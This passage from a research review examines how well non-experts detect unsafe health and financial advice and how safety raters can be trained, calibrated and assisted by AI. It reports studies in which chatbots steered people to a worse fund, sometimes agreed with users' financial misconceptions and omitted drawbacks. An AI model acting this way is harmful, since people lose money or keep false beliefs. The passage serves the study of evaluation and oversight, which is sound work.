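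In the third experiment by Shekar and colleagues, the label "doctor" made people trust the accurate AI answers more but had no significant effect on their trust in the inaccurate ones. This is weak evidence that people give a doctor's name less weight when the advice is bad, because the experiment divided 100 participants between three labels and could easily have missed a real effect on the inaccurate answers. Labels can influence physicians too, so it is sensible to hide the source from everyone who rates the answers.

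### Why the results differ

The studies that allow the calculation give very different pictures of non-experts' ability:

| Wrong answers that raters had to spot | Wrong answers flagged | Sound answers flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, HealthQA | 59% | 9% | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| Wrong advice about five common problems | 58% | 14% | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Planted errors, MedicationQA | 55% | 33% | 0.6 | 0.2 |
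| GPT-3 answers that physicians marked down | 13% | 5% | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Planted errors, LiveQA | 47% | 39% | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Participants missed many of GPT-3's wrong answers partly because they had a high threshold for rejecting an answer. People judging the planted errors knew they were looking for hallucinations and had to mark the wrong words whenever they found one. Shekar and colleagues' participants only had to say whether an answer was valid, as one of several questions, and they accepted nearly everything. Their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, measured by d′, was about the same as that of the people who judged the MedicationQA answers, who flagged four times as many of the wrong ones. A study that asks about validity or trust will therefore tend to make non-experts look more gullible than one that asks them to find mistakes, even if the two groups are equally able.

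The best explanation for the differences in d′, which the threshold cannot explain, is how far an error conflicts with what ordinary people already believe. The experiment by Landrum and colleagues supports this explanation. All the advice in two of their scenarios was meant to be accurate, but some of it went against common expectations. For chest discomfort, for example, the unexpected advice was to treat acid reflux because the circumstances made a heart attack unlikely, and the expected advice was to seek emergency care. People rated the unexpected advice less credible (3.12) than the expected advice (3.46). The gap was larger for chest discomfort (0.48 points) than for diet and cholesterol (0.20 points), and it did not depend significantly on who had supposedly given the advice.

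People who judge advice by whether it sounds right will reject some good advice because it is surprising and accept some dangerous advice because it is familiar. Accepting dangerous advice is the much worse mistake in a safety evaluation. Rejecting the reflux advice might send someone to hospital unnecessarily, but accepting "eye strain" as the cause of a serious headache might keep someone from going when they need to.

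Non-experts can do well on one set of answers and badly on another because they judge answers against what they already know. Most people reject a claim that heartburn is never dangerous because it conflicts with common sense. One planted answer in MedHalu gave exposure to cold as the main cause of pneumonia, which is wrong but matches what many people grew up hearing. An error about a drug dose or an interaction between two medicines may not conflict with anything a non-expert knows, in which case raters can do little more than guess.

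Obviousness is not a complete explanation, because none of these studies had independent judges rate how obvious each error was. Such ratings would be inexpensive and would make the results much easier to compare. Until they are available, a figure such as 58% applies to the mix of errors in that test. If a developer's chatbot no longer makes blatant mistakes, its raters will probably catch a smaller share of those that remain.

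Missing warnings are likely to be among the hardest remaining errors to spot, as missing steps were for Park and colleagues' workers, but these health studies hardly tested whether people notice them. MedHalu's three types of error do not include omissions, and Afolabi and colleagues asked only the physicians about completeness.

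## How well non-experts spot unsafe financial advice

Non-experts have less experience to draw on when judging financial advice than health advice. Most people have had many headaches and fevers, but they choose a mortgage or a retirement fund only a few times in their lives. *Learning and Confirmation Bias* (Agnew, Bateman and colleagues, 2018) points out that people have little chance to learn from such rare decisions, and the results often come late.

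Suppose two funds hold the same shares, but one charges an extra 1% a year. If the cheaper fund grows by 6% a year after fees and the other by 5%, $10,000 becomes about $57,400 in the cheaper fund and $43,200 in the other after 30 years. After one year the gap is only $100, which few people would notice in a market that can easily move by 15%.

Luck also makes it harder to judge financial advice by its results. Someone advised to put all their savings into one company may double their money, while someone sensibly advised to spread theirs across hundreds of companies may lose a fifth in a crash. The first person will probably remember the advice they got as good, and the second as bad.

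### Wrong facts and unsuitable recommendations

A wrong tax limit is a factual error, whoever receives the advice. A rater who thinks to check it can do so in a minute on a government website.

A recommendation can be unsuitable even if every statement in it is true. Putting savings into a global share fund is reasonable for a 30-year-old saving for retirement, but dangerous for someone who needs the money for a house deposit next spring. To judge the recommendation, a rater has to know when the client needs the money, what they owe and how much they could afford to lose. Kempermann and colleagues found that automated safety scores also change with the client's circumstances.

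Researchers usually avoid this problem by testing people on questions with one right answer. The results are easier to score, but they provide little evidence of whether non-experts notice unsuitable advice.

### Choosing between two advisers

The most useful baseline is an experiment with human advisers. Agnew, Bateman and colleagues (2014), in *Individual Judgment and Trust Formation*, showed 1,274 Australian adults videos of two financial advisers, both played by actors. On each of four topics, one adviser gave correct advice and the other incorrect advice. Participants chose which advice they would be more likely to follow, and each correct choice earned an entry in a prize draw. *Management Science* later published the study as *First Impressions Matter*.

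Participants chose the correct advice 83% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The correct advice was to pay off credit card debt with an inheritance, merge three retirement accounts, spread money across many companies' shares, and pick the cheapest of several nearly identical index funds (funds that track the whole share market).

Before the main experiment, Agnew and colleagues had 240 other people label each piece of advice as good or bad. This is closer to what a safety rater does, and the results are less impressive:

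| Topic | Chose the correct adviser | Called the bad advice bad | Called the good advice bad | d′ from the choices | d′ from the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card debt | 93% | 81% | 9% | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| Merging accounts | 90% | 70% | 7% | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Spreading investments | 81% | 65% | 21% | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Index fund fees | 68% | 57% | 34% | 0.7 | 0.6 |

The label percentages are averages over the two orders in which people saw the advice. The d′ values, which measure how well people tell good advice from bad, follow from the published percentages. For a choice between two answers, the formula is:

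d′ = √2 × z(share choosing correctly)

The √2 is needed because the chooser compares two levels of suspicion, and the difference between them varies more than either level alone. For fund fees, 68% correct gives 1.41 × 0.47, or about 0.7.

The two columns of d′ nearly match, although different people did each task. People were therefore about equally able in both, and choosing between a good and a bad answer is easier than judging one answer alone. On merging accounts, 90% picked the right adviser when choosing between two, but 30% of those who had to label the bad advice accepted it. Comparing pairs of chatbot answers helps raters in the same way if one of the answers is sound, but it won't reveal an error that both contain.

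Even the labelling task helped people somewhat, because everyone saw both the good and the bad advice on a topic, one after the other. People who saw only the bad advice might have accepted it more often.

Fund fees may have been the hardest topic because the bad advice in the script sounded like common sense. The bad adviser told people to avoid cheap funds because "you get what you pay for", which is a sensible rule for shoes but not for funds that all track the same market. The bad advice on retirement accounts also misused a sound principle, by presenting three sets of fees as a way to diversify. The bad advice on debt, which was to ignore an expensive credit card balance, sounded less like common sense. In health, too, people seemed to accept errors that fitted what they already believed.

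### First impressions and credentials

Agnew and colleagues had participants watch the same two advisers on four topics and then compare the advisers on qualities such as trustworthiness and competence. The researchers treated debt and merging accounts as easy topics, and fees and diversification as hard ones.

Participants mainly penalised mistakes they could recognise. Some advisers gave good advice on the easy topics, which came first and last, and bad advice on the two hard topics in between. Participants rated them about as trustworthy and competent as advisers who were right every time. Each of these advisers was paired with a rival who gave bad advice on the first topic but good advice on both hard ones. Participants gave the rivals little credit for the advice that followed their first mistake.

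In their 2018 follow-up, Agnew and colleagues explain this with a model of how a client's opinion changes. Let λ be the client's belief that the adviser is good, and s the chance that a good adviser gives good advice. After advice that the client recognises as good, the belief becomes:

new λ = sλ / [sλ + (1 − s)(1 − λ)]

Suppose s is 0.75 and the client starts undecided about the adviser, at 50%. One piece of clearly good advice raises the client's trust in the adviser to 75%. The adviser then gives bad advice on two topics that the client doesn't understand. A rational client would learn nothing from it and stay at 75%. A client with confirmation bias, who reads unclear evidence as support for an existing opinion, would count both pieces as good advice, and their trust would rise to 90% and then to 96%.

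In the follow-up experiment, almost two-thirds of participants made choices that fitted the biased version. People who rate many answers in a row from one chatbot may make the same mistake, particularly if the early questions are easy. Mixing answers from several unnamed chatbots would be a simple precaution.

Credentials had a smaller effect than the quality of the advice. For one adviser in each pair, the words "Certified Financial Planner" appeared on screen for a few seconds. In participants' first choice, lacking this label reduced an adviser's chance of being chosen by 4.5 percentage points, whereas giving bad advice reduced it by 63 points. Agnew and colleagues expect credentials to matter more in real life, where good advice is harder to recognise.

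People were also poor at telling real credentials from invented ones. Agnew and colleagues asked people in the earlier test which of 11 qualifications a good adviser was most likely to hold. The real Certified Financial Planner title came first, but the next two, "Master Financial Planner" and "Qualified Financial Planner with High Designation", were invented.

### Clients who were happy with poor advice

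The experiment used short scripts about imaginary situations. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), the national financial regulator, examined real advice in 2011 for its *REP 279 Shadow shopping study of retirement advice* (2012). In the study, 64 people who wanted help with retirement planning found their own advisers and passed on the advice they received. ASIC graded the advice against standards it had developed with a panel of 12 experts. It rated 3% of the examples (two) good, 58% adequate and 39% poor.

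Clients rated the advice much more highly than ASIC did. Professional Planner's *Consumers can't tell good advice from bad* (2012) reports that 86% called their advice good. According to the investment website InvestSMART, about 81% trusted it "a lot" and only 5% called it poor. ASIC judged 3% of the advice to be good, although Agnew and colleagues, who cite the study, give the figure as 5%.

Comparing the 86% of clients who called their advice good with the 3% of plans that ASIC rated good exaggerates the clients' mistake. ASIC rated most of the advice adequate, and a client who called adequate advice "good" was being generous but had not missed anything dangerous. The 25 plans that ASIC rated poor are a better test. About 9 of the 64 clients did not call their advice good. Even if all 9 had received poor plans, the other 16 clients with poor plans (64%) must have called them good. At most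 three clients can have recognised a poor plan as poor.

Those clients had far more information than a rater who reads a chatbot's answer, since they knew their own circumstances and had met the adviser. They seem to have relied heavily on the meeting. Professional Planner reports that they judged advisers by how trustworthy they appeared and whether they seemed to ask the right questions, and that some clients had not properly read the written advice.

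Many of the faults were also omissions, which are hard for non-experts to notice. Some advisers did not discuss the client's debts, and about 44% of the written plans did not cover how long the money would last.

Clients can rate good advice poorly because it is unwelcome. In the speech *ASIC's financial adviser work for 2012–13*, Kell (2012), a commissioner at the regulator, says that some clients who received better advice rated it lower than others rated poor advice. The advisers who gave the better advice had told these clients that their goals were unrealistic and that they needed to control their debts, save more or work for longer. Developers who train chatbots on users' ratings could have the same problem.

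The study included only 64 clients, all aged between 50 and 68, so the exact percentages are uncertain. It is still unusually valuable because both the advice and the clients' needs were real.

### Chatbots as investment advisers

In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025) tested whether people chose suitable investments with AI advice. They recruited 64 people interested in investing from a university and kept 60 after removing invalid data. Each participant played an investor described in a short written story, such as a cautious saver who wanted regular dividends. A chatbot interviewed the participant about what this investor wanted, then discussed four companies' shares, one at a time. The participant then ranked the four shares by how much they wanted to invest in each.

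A financial expert had already scored the shares by how many of the investor's three preferences each one met. The researchers compared the two rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when they are identical, 0 when unrelated and −1 when reversed. A higher correlation means the chatbot did more to help people find suitable shares.

Each participant used two chatbots. One group of 29 compared a general chatbot with one that used the results of the interview. The other group, of 31, compared two personalised chatbots, which the researchers had told to behave in an extroverted or a conscientious way. Participants did not know about these instructions.

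| Chatbot | Match with the expert's ranking | Willing to use it (1 to 7) | Content to rely on it (1 to 7) | Satisfied overall (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 0.11 | 5.3 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| Personalised | 0.31 | 5.5 | 5.2 | 5.7 |
| Extroverted | 0.12 | 5.5 | 5.2 | 5.6 |
| Conscientious | 0.26 | 4.9 | 5.0 | 5.3 |

Takayanagi and colleagues conclude that people could not reliably tell good advisers from bad ones. The clearest evidence comes from participants whose interviews had gone well, with the chatbot picking up more than half of the investor's preferences. Their rankings matched the expert's much more closely with the personalised chatbot (0.48) than with the general one (0.11), but their ratings of the two chatbots did not differ significantly.

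Participants may still have sensed a difference that was too small for a study of this size to confirm. In that comparison, the personalised chatbot had the higher average on all seven questions about the adviser.

People were significantly more willing to use the extroverted chatbot, but the evidence that it gave worse advice is weak. The gap between the two personalities was only 0.14, and rankings of four items vary so much by chance that an average over 31 people has a margin of error of roughly 0.2. The researchers report no significance test for this gap.

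The extroverted chatbot used more positive words and fewer negative or uncertain ones than the conscientious chatbot. The researchers found that its advice focused on the attractions of an investment and left out serious drawbacks, while the conscientious chatbot's advice was more balanced. Seven of the 31 participants described the extroverted chatbot as clear, assertive and cheerful, and the conscientious one as analytical but less confident. People preferred the extroverted chatbot despite these omissions, probably partly because of its manner.

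When the interview went badly, the personalised chatbot's users did worse than chance, with a correlation of −0.23. Some of these interviews failed because participants confused growth shares with value shares or gave contradictory answers. The chatbot then tailored its advice to an inaccurate profile of them. Clients in this position would find it hard to notice that the advice is unsuitable, because it matches what they said.

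All four chatbots ran on Llama-3.1 8B, a small and long outdated model, so the study doesn't show how well current chatbots give advice. Its findings about what people like in an adviser should remain valid for longer.

### The same advice in different styles

Style and content varied together in that experiment. Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026), in *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*, tried to separate them. They wrote eight scenarios about decisions such as paying off a credit card, buying travel insurance and holding too much of one company's shares. For each scenario, GPT-5.3 Instant wrote advice in the neutral, analytical style of an AI assistant, and a researcher checked it for accuracy. The researchers rewrote the advice by hand in the measured style of a financial planner and again in the chatty style of an online forum, keeping the facts, numbers,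 main reasoning and recommendation the same.

Each of 285 American adults rated four pieces of advice, which gave 1,140 sets of ratings. A second paper, *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026), analyses the same ratings, so the two papers count as one experiment.

Participants thought the expert-style advice was less likely than the AI-style advice to cause financial harm (d = −0.27) or to mislead someone with limited financial knowledge (d = −0.30). Here d is the difference between two averages in standard deviations, not d′. They also found the expert style easier to read (d = 0.47) and a better fit for the person in the scenario (d = 0.39). They also thought the forum style was less likely to mislead than the AI style (d = −0.26), but not significantly less likely to cause harm.

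These effects are small on average, but they could matter when raters have to flag answers. Suppose raters' concern follows a bell curve and they flag the 20% of AI-style answers that worry them most. If the expert style lowers concern by 0.27 standard deviations, the same raters would flag only about 13% of the expert-style answers. A developer could then change its chatbot's tone and have about a third fewer answers flagged as unsafe.

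The experiment cannot show whether people miss more errors in expert-style advice, because all the advice was meant to be sound. As with confident wording, the style might make people worse at telling sound advice from wrong advice (a lower d′), or it might only shift their threshold for calling advice wrong. To find out, researchers would need to repeat the experiment with some wrong advice in each style.

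The content may also have differed between styles. Three people who didn't know the intended styles checked the texts, and in all eight scenarios a majority agreed that the facts, recommendation and main reasoning matched. But they flagged possibly important extra information in five of the eight, mostly in the forum versions. The expert style was also designed to include explicit trade-offs and longer-term planning, so a reader who felt safer with advice that set out the trade-offs was arguably responding to its content.

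Source labels mattered less than the style of the advice. Some participants saw the correct label, some saw a wrong one and some saw none. An "expert" label made the source seem more knowledgeable, but no label significantly changed how worried people were about harm or being misled. AI-style advice gained the most from a false label. Its ratings for overall quality and for fit were each 0.47 standard deviations higher with an expert label than with no label, although Kapadia and colleagues treat this comparison as descriptive.

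The type of decision affected people's concern more than the style of the advice did. In *Trustworthy FinAInce*, Kapadia and colleagues combined the ratings for harm and misleadingness into one score. The score was 0.44 standard deviations higher when the stakes were high, 0.29 lower when an established financial principle could settle the question, and 0.25 lower when the advice was in the expert style. Worrying more about a large decision is reasonable, but it means that raters could flag sound advice about a house more often than poor advice about travel insurance. Some of the differences may come from the particular scenarios, because the study used only one for each combination of features.

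### Following bad advice

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have planted errors in AI-written financial answers and counted how many of the errors non-experts caught. The evidence is therefore thinner than in health, where MedHalu and a survey by Denecke and Gabarron allow such a calculation.

The closest experiment measured whether people followed bad advice. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, asked people to choose between two fictional index funds, one strictly better than the other. The experiment had 3,700 participants, according to University of Bayreuth's *How AI Influences Financial Decisions* (2026). When a chatbot promoted the better fund, the share of people who chose it rose by more than 20 percentage points. When it promoted the worse fund, that share fell by almost 30 points.

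This is strong evidence that bad AI advice can change decisions, because neither luck nor personal circumstances could justify choosing the worse fund. Telling people that the chatbot came from a bank with an interest in the outcome did not weaken its influence. Human advisers who were paid to persuade also moved people towards the fund they promoted, but significantly less than the chatbot.

People were choosing a fund, not checking a finished answer for faults, so the fall of almost 30 points does not measure how often they spot unsafe advice.

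Chatbots can also do harm by leaving a user's mistake uncorrected. *Breaking Bad Financial Habits* (Ross, So and Lo, 2026) had people talk with a chatbot about a financial misconception they held. When the researchers told the chatbot to correct the misconception, belief in it fell about 49 points more, on a scale from −100 to 100, than in a comparison group that did an unrelated task. When they told the chatbot only to discuss it, average belief hardly changed, but 27.6% of people became surer of the misconception by at least five points, compared with 10.8% of the comparison group.

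One likely reason is that the chatbot did not consistently disagree. When Ross and colleagues repeatedly asked GPT-4o, an older model, about common misconceptions, it sometimes agreed with them. A non-expert rater who holds the same misconception would see nothing wrong with such an answer, and asking a chatbot might only make them more certain. In Ross and colleagues' first experiment, participants with less financial knowledge tended to find the finance chatbot more credible. That made them easier to correct, but it could also make them easier to mislead when the chatbot was wrong.

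## Training and calibrating non-expert raters

A rater who believes expensive funds perform better will approve bad advice about fees, however carefully they read it. Another rater may know the facts but think a missing warning doesn't count as unsafe. These raters need different help, so it helps to separate four things training can change.

| What training can change | Typical problem | Methods that mainly reach it |
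|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the field | The rater doesn't know that extra potassium can harm people with kidney disease | Reference sources, AI assistance |
| Understanding of the criterion | The rater thinks an omission can't make an answer unsafe | Guidelines, calibration rounds, frame-of-reference training, narrow questions |
| Threshold for saying "unsafe" | The rater has doubts but flags an answer only when nearly certain | Borderline examples, feedback on gold items |
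| Attention | The rater skims and passes everything | Qualification tests, gold items, gated instruction |

Most of the evidence on training and calibrating raters comes from other tasks, such as rating job performance, grading school essays and fact-checking. No published trial appears to have randomly assigned non-experts to training and measured how much unsafe health or financial advice they then caught. The results below can help identify promising methods, but not predict how much a safety team would gain from them.

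Higher sensitivity after training does not by itself show better judgement, because raters who flag more answers overall also catch more unsafe ones. A trial of training therefore also needs to report false alarms or d′.

### Guidelines and calibration rounds

A written guideline has to specify whether omissions count as unsafe, how likely the harm must be, and whether raters should imagine an average reader or a vulnerable one. Paired examples, one safe and one unsafe, are more useful than obvious examples, which raters already agree on. One pair could be the same advice on a child's fever with and without the warning about babies under three months. Another could be the same share fund recommended to someone saving for retirement and to someone who needs the money next spring.

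The people who write a guideline rarely foresee every unclear case. Calibration rounds find these cases before the main rating begins:

1. Several raters judge the same small batch of answers separately.
2. The organiser picks out the answers on which they differed.
3. The raters explain their verdicts to each other, with the guideline in front of them.
4. The organiser revises the guideline and adds the disputed answers as examples.
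5. The raters judge a fresh batch, and the process repeats if they still apply the guideline differently.

Experts also need calibration. In *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, six Kenyan family physicians scored health answers on 11 criteria, including the likelihood of harm, its severity and the omission of critical information. All six had experience rating AI answers, but they still discussed unclear ratings as a group before the full evaluation.

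*A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support* (2020) is the closest example with crowd workers, who rated supportive messages. Each worker practised on ten examples with written feedback, spent an hour on the phone with the researchers and then labelled 20 trial items. The researchers checked those labels by hand, dropped two workers, gave the others more feedback and then spot-checked each of them at least twice. They found that workers' questions during the call helped greatly to clear up ambiguities. However, the study had no untrained comparison group, so it can't show how much the training improved the ratings.

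Group discussion may do more to improve the guideline than to teach individual raters. In *Comparing the Effectiveness of Self-Paced and Collaborative Frame-of-Reference Training*, Raczynski (2014) randomly assigned 66 essay raters to train either in a group or at their own pace while meeting individually with a trainer. They all then scored the same 50 essays, which experts had already scored. The two groups were equally accurate, although group training took more time and cost more. All the raters had scored essays before, and complete beginners might benefit more from discussion.

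### Frame-of-reference training

Personnel psychologists developed frame-of-reference training for people who rate employees. It largely replaced rater error training, which warned raters against suspicious patterns, such as too many high scores or the same score for every quality.

Raczynski describes a 1980 experiment by Bernardin and Pence that exposed the problem with the older method. The researchers divided 72 students into three groups and had them rate two instructors. Students trained to avoid the suspicious patterns produced fewer of them, but their ratings were further from the reference ratings than those of untrained students. The training taught them what good ratings tend to look like but did not help them judge the instructors.

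Frame-of-reference training concentrates on the performance itself, and a session usually lasts between 45 and 75 minutes:

1. The trainer defines each quality and describes what poor, average and good performance look like.
2. Raters score a practice example.
3. They compare their scores with the experts' score, and the trainer explains the reasons for it.

In a 1984 experiment by Pulakos, which Raczynski also reviews, 108 students received frame-of-reference training, rater error training, both or neither. They then rated videos of managers talking to employees. Students with only frame-of-reference training were the most accurate, and those with only rater error training were the least accurate.

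Later research supports this result. In *Rater training revisited*, Roch, Woehr and colleagues (2012) pooled more than four times as many studies as a 1994 meta-analysis and concluded that frame-of-reference training improves accuracy. Raczynski describes the effect in the 1994 review as large. The size of the gain depends on how researchers define accuracy. In Roch and colleagues' analysis, one of the measures that improved most was Borman's differential accuracy, which tracks how well a rater's scores rise and fall with the experts' from one person to the next. A rater who is always a point too strict can still do well on this measure, so the improvement is probably closer to a higher d′ than to a shift in threshold.

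Raters can still differ in strictness after training. In a 1998 study by Weigle, also in Raczynski's review, 16 essay raters became more consistent with themselves after training, but some were still harsher than others. For safety ratings, a team could therefore use expert-labelled answers to measure each rater's threshold for calling an answer unsafe, then adjust for it when combining verdicts.

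In *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity*, Maniar randomly assigned 47 surgeons to frame-of-reference training or no training before they assessed trainees' stitching and knot-tying. The training had no significant effect. The surgeons may already have shared a standard, in which case non-experts would have more to gain. The trial was also small enough to miss a modest improvement.

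To use frame-of-reference training for AI advice, an expert would replace employee qualities with types of danger, such as a wrong dose, a missing warning or an unsuitable investment, and prepare example answers that show each type at several levels of severity. This would teach raters what to look for, but they would still need medical knowledge to recognise a dangerous dose that the training didn't cover.

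### Tests, gold items and gated instruction

Qualification tests mainly select raters, but they can also teach them if they come with feedback. For *Controlled Crowdsourcing for High-Quality QA-SRL Annotation* (2019), a language-labelling project, researchers invited workers who had done reasonably well in an open trial. These workers labelled two sets of 15 items, and after each set they received an email listing where their labels differed from the experts'. The training took about two hours of each worker's time and about half an hour of a trainer's time per worker. The project trained 30 people and kept 11.

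Keeping only the best third of a group of raters raises the average score even if nobody has learned anything. It also means the remaining raters may no longer represent the whole group. That may not matter to a developer that only wants good labels, but a study of what ordinary users notice can't exclude two-thirds of its raters.

Gold items, whose right answers are known in advance, let researchers keep checking raters during the real work. In *Exploiting Asymmetry for Synthetic Training Data Generation* (2023), crowd workers read a sentence and marked which facts from a list it contained. One or two of every ten tasks were gold items, in which the researchers had paired a sentence with facts from a different one, so the right response was to mark nothing. These items catch workers who mark facts at random, but a worker who never marked anything would pass them all.

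Gold items in safety work can fail in the same way. If unsafe answers are as rare among them as in ordinary chatbot traffic, a worker who marks every answer safe will get most of them right. The set needs enough unsafe items to catch that worker, but a large number might lead raters to expect danger and lower their threshold for calling an answer unsafe.

Gold items should also vary in difficulty. Hosking and colleagues' crowd workers nearly always noticed a deliberately mismatched answer but missed most of the errors in assertive answers, so an obvious gold item tests only attention. Failing an obvious item is a good reason to remove a rater, but raters who fail a subtle one should get feedback instead, because honest and careful non-experts will often get it wrong.

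Gated instruction, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2016, combines these steps. Workers go through interactive lessons, must pass a test before they can start, and then face hidden control items as they work. *Re-TACRED* (2021) used a similar process to relabel a large collection of sentences according to how the people and organisations in them were related. It required a perfect score on a separate test for each of eight groups of sentences. It then used about 2,000 control sentences to remove roughly 10% of the annotators who had passed, and reports that this significantly improved the data.

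Requiring a perfect score is reasonable only when the answers are clear-cut. A careful rater with a 90% chance of getting each borderline safety question right would have only a 35% chance of a perfect score on a ten-question test.

The gate also makes workers take the lessons seriously. In early trials of *Cicero* (2018), a system in which crowd workers argue about their answers, many workers rushed through the training and then performed inconsistently. *Cicero* first tried selecting people who wrote more complex explanations, but this had little effect and greatly reduced the number of workers. It then switched to a gate that introduced the rules one at a time and gave feedback on each answer.

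### Narrow yes-or-no questions

To answer "Is this advice safe?", a rater must notice every claim and omission, judge how dangerous each one is and combine the results. An expert can do some of that work in advance by writing narrower questions. For a child's fever, the expert could ask, "Does the answer include the fact that a baby under three months with a temperature above 38°C needs emergency care?" A careful reader can answer this without medical training. Such questions are especially helpful for catching omissions, since the rater can see from them what the advice should include. However, someone with the right knowledge has to write questions for each topic.

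Simpler answer options can also improve agreement. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), two people labelled a language model's answers on a five-level scale. Their kappa was 0.54 or 0.45 (the paper gives both figures), but it rose to 0.68 when the researchers reduced the scale to whether the model had made a correction. This increase in agreement doesn't mean that either person became more accurate.

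After trying other formats in a pilot, *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) used a yes-or-no question: was the chatbot's reply reasonable? Its researchers concluded that making people choose the more reasonable of two replies would add noise and lower agreement if people see reasonableness as all-or-nothing. Comparisons worked well in Agnew and colleagues' experiment on financial advisers, but there one adviser was right and the other wrong. If both answers are safe, a rater who has to pick one will choose on some other basis, such as style.

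Breaking a question into parts can obscure the whole. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, had GPT-5-mini divide difficult questions into an average of nearly nine smaller ones. People answered the parts on which the model had the lowest confidence, and the model combined the results. Compared with people working alone, this method was 10 percentage points more accurate on questions that required web searches and 25 points more accurate on questions about long texts, but about 42 points less accurate on graduate-level science questions. Each figure comes from a small number of questions.

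The method produced no gain in tests of whether an AI system was being deceptive. When a suspicious conversation was about gardening, for example, the model wrote smaller questions about gardening and none about whether the AI was behaving suspiciously. A human expert might have divided the task better, but a checklist for financial advice could fail in the same way. Raters could confirm the tax rate, the fees and the risk warning and still miss that the investment is wrong for the client. They should still answer an overall question about safety at the end.

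Long checklists also produce more false alarms. Suppose a checklist has eight questions, and on each one a rater has an independent 3% chance of wrongly objecting to a safe answer. If one objection is enough to flag the answer, raters will flag 22% of safe answers.

### Reference sources and AI assistance

Raters who lack subject knowledge need more than web access to catch errors. Hosking and colleagues told their workers to check facts online, but the workers still missed most errors. A rater has to suspect a claim before looking it up, then find a reliable page and interpret it correctly.

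An AI assistant can do some of the work of training and calibrating raters. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports an influential early test at Anthropic. The paper uses medical advice to illustrate the problem of supervising a model that knows more than its users, but the experiment used multiple-choice questions. Participants could question an often-wrong chatbot as many times as they liked.

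On specialised exam questions, people alone and the chatbot alone each got 57.2% right, and people with the chatbot got 75.4%. When people had five minutes to answer questions about a long story, their accuracy rose from 48.6% alone to 76.8% with the chatbot. Participants learned to trust the chatbot on single facts and to distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. Many started a new conversation to see whether it would give the same answer.

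For each task, the researchers excluded the results of the best performer in the group of five. Participants saw the correct answer after every question, which real raters rarely do, yet their accuracy with the chatbot rose by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of the work. The questions covered so many subjects that one answer seldom helped with the next. Feedback on gold items probably has the same limit. It can teach a rater to look for missing warnings, but learning about one drug interaction doesn't help a rater recognize a different one.

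More recent trials show that the form of the help matters. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), crowd workers judged the accuracy of sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. An AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and reached a verdict. Different groups saw different parts of its output. The main comparison used 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was unsure and about 60% accurate.

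Workers without help judged 69.3% of these sentences correctly. Workers shown the search results and selected quotations, but not the fact-checker's reasoning or verdict, judged 73.3% correctly. They did better than workers without help when the hidden verdict was right, and no worse when it was wrong. Showing search results without the quotations made no clear difference.

When workers also saw the reasoning and verdict, they did much better on sentences the fact-checker had judged correctly, but significantly worse than unaided workers on those it had got wrong. The two effects roughly cancelled out. Showing workers two opposing arguments prevented this over-reliance, but didn't help them when the fact-checker was right.

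Xu and colleagues helped people more directly by showing them GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers with explanations. On 122 questions where the model had low confidence, people's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's own 37.7%. The gain was 17.4 points where the model was right and a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong. People mostly adopted good suggestions and did not become clearly better at catching bad ones. They also tended to favour the first suggestion when the second was correct.

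On this evidence, the safest design for health or financial advice is to show raters quotations from a trusted source, such as a health service or tax authority, and let them judge the advice themselves. If the assistant gives verdicts and makes the same mistake as the chatbot under test, it could lead raters to accept that mistake.

An assistant may also become less useful as raters gain experience. Jain and colleagues later repeated the experiment with the same pool of workers, who by then had more practice. Unaided accuracy on the full set of 1,918 sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, though some of that gain could have come from weaker workers leaving. Quotations no longer made a significant difference, and showing the fact-checker's full output with its confidence now lowered accuracy. A team that gives its raters an assistant should therefore retest it as they become more practiced.

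### Confidence calibration

Raters can also say how sure they are. Confidence calibration is the match between that figure and how often they are right. Suppose a rater judges 100 expert-labelled answers and gives one of three levels of confidence each time:

| Stated confidence | Verdicts | Correct verdicts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30 | 18 | 60% |
| 80% | 40 | 28 | 70% |
| 95% | 30 | 24 | 80% |

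This rater is right more often when more confident, so the figures are informative, but the two higher levels are overconfident. The Brier score combines both qualities in one number. With p for the stated confidence, and o equal to 1 if the verdict was right and 0 if it was wrong:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Lower scores are better. A correct verdict given with 95% confidence adds 0.0025 to the total before averaging, while a wrong one adds 0.9025. The rater in the table scores 0.215. Someone equally accurate who said "70%" every time would score 0.210, so the rater's overconfidence outweighs the benefit of knowing which verdicts were shakier. A team can correct for this by reading "95%" from this rater as 80% and "80%" as 70%, which lowers the score to 0.204. Raters get the best score on average by stating what they actually believe.

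The Brier score has the same weakness as accuracy when unsafe answers are rare. If 10% of answers are unsafe, a rater who calls every answer safe with 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated and gets an excellent score of 0.09, but never identifies an unsafe answer. The Brier score should be reported alongside sensitivity, or calculated separately for safe and unsafe answers.

AI assistance can make confidence better or worse calibrated. In Bowman and colleagues' experiment, it raised average confidence on the exam questions from 54% to 80%. Accuracy rose less, so the average gap between the two grew from 6 points to 12. When the group's combined confidence in an exam answer reached the maximum of 99%, the answer was right only 81% of the time. On the story questions, where people had been underconfident without assistance, the gap shrank from 17 points to 7.

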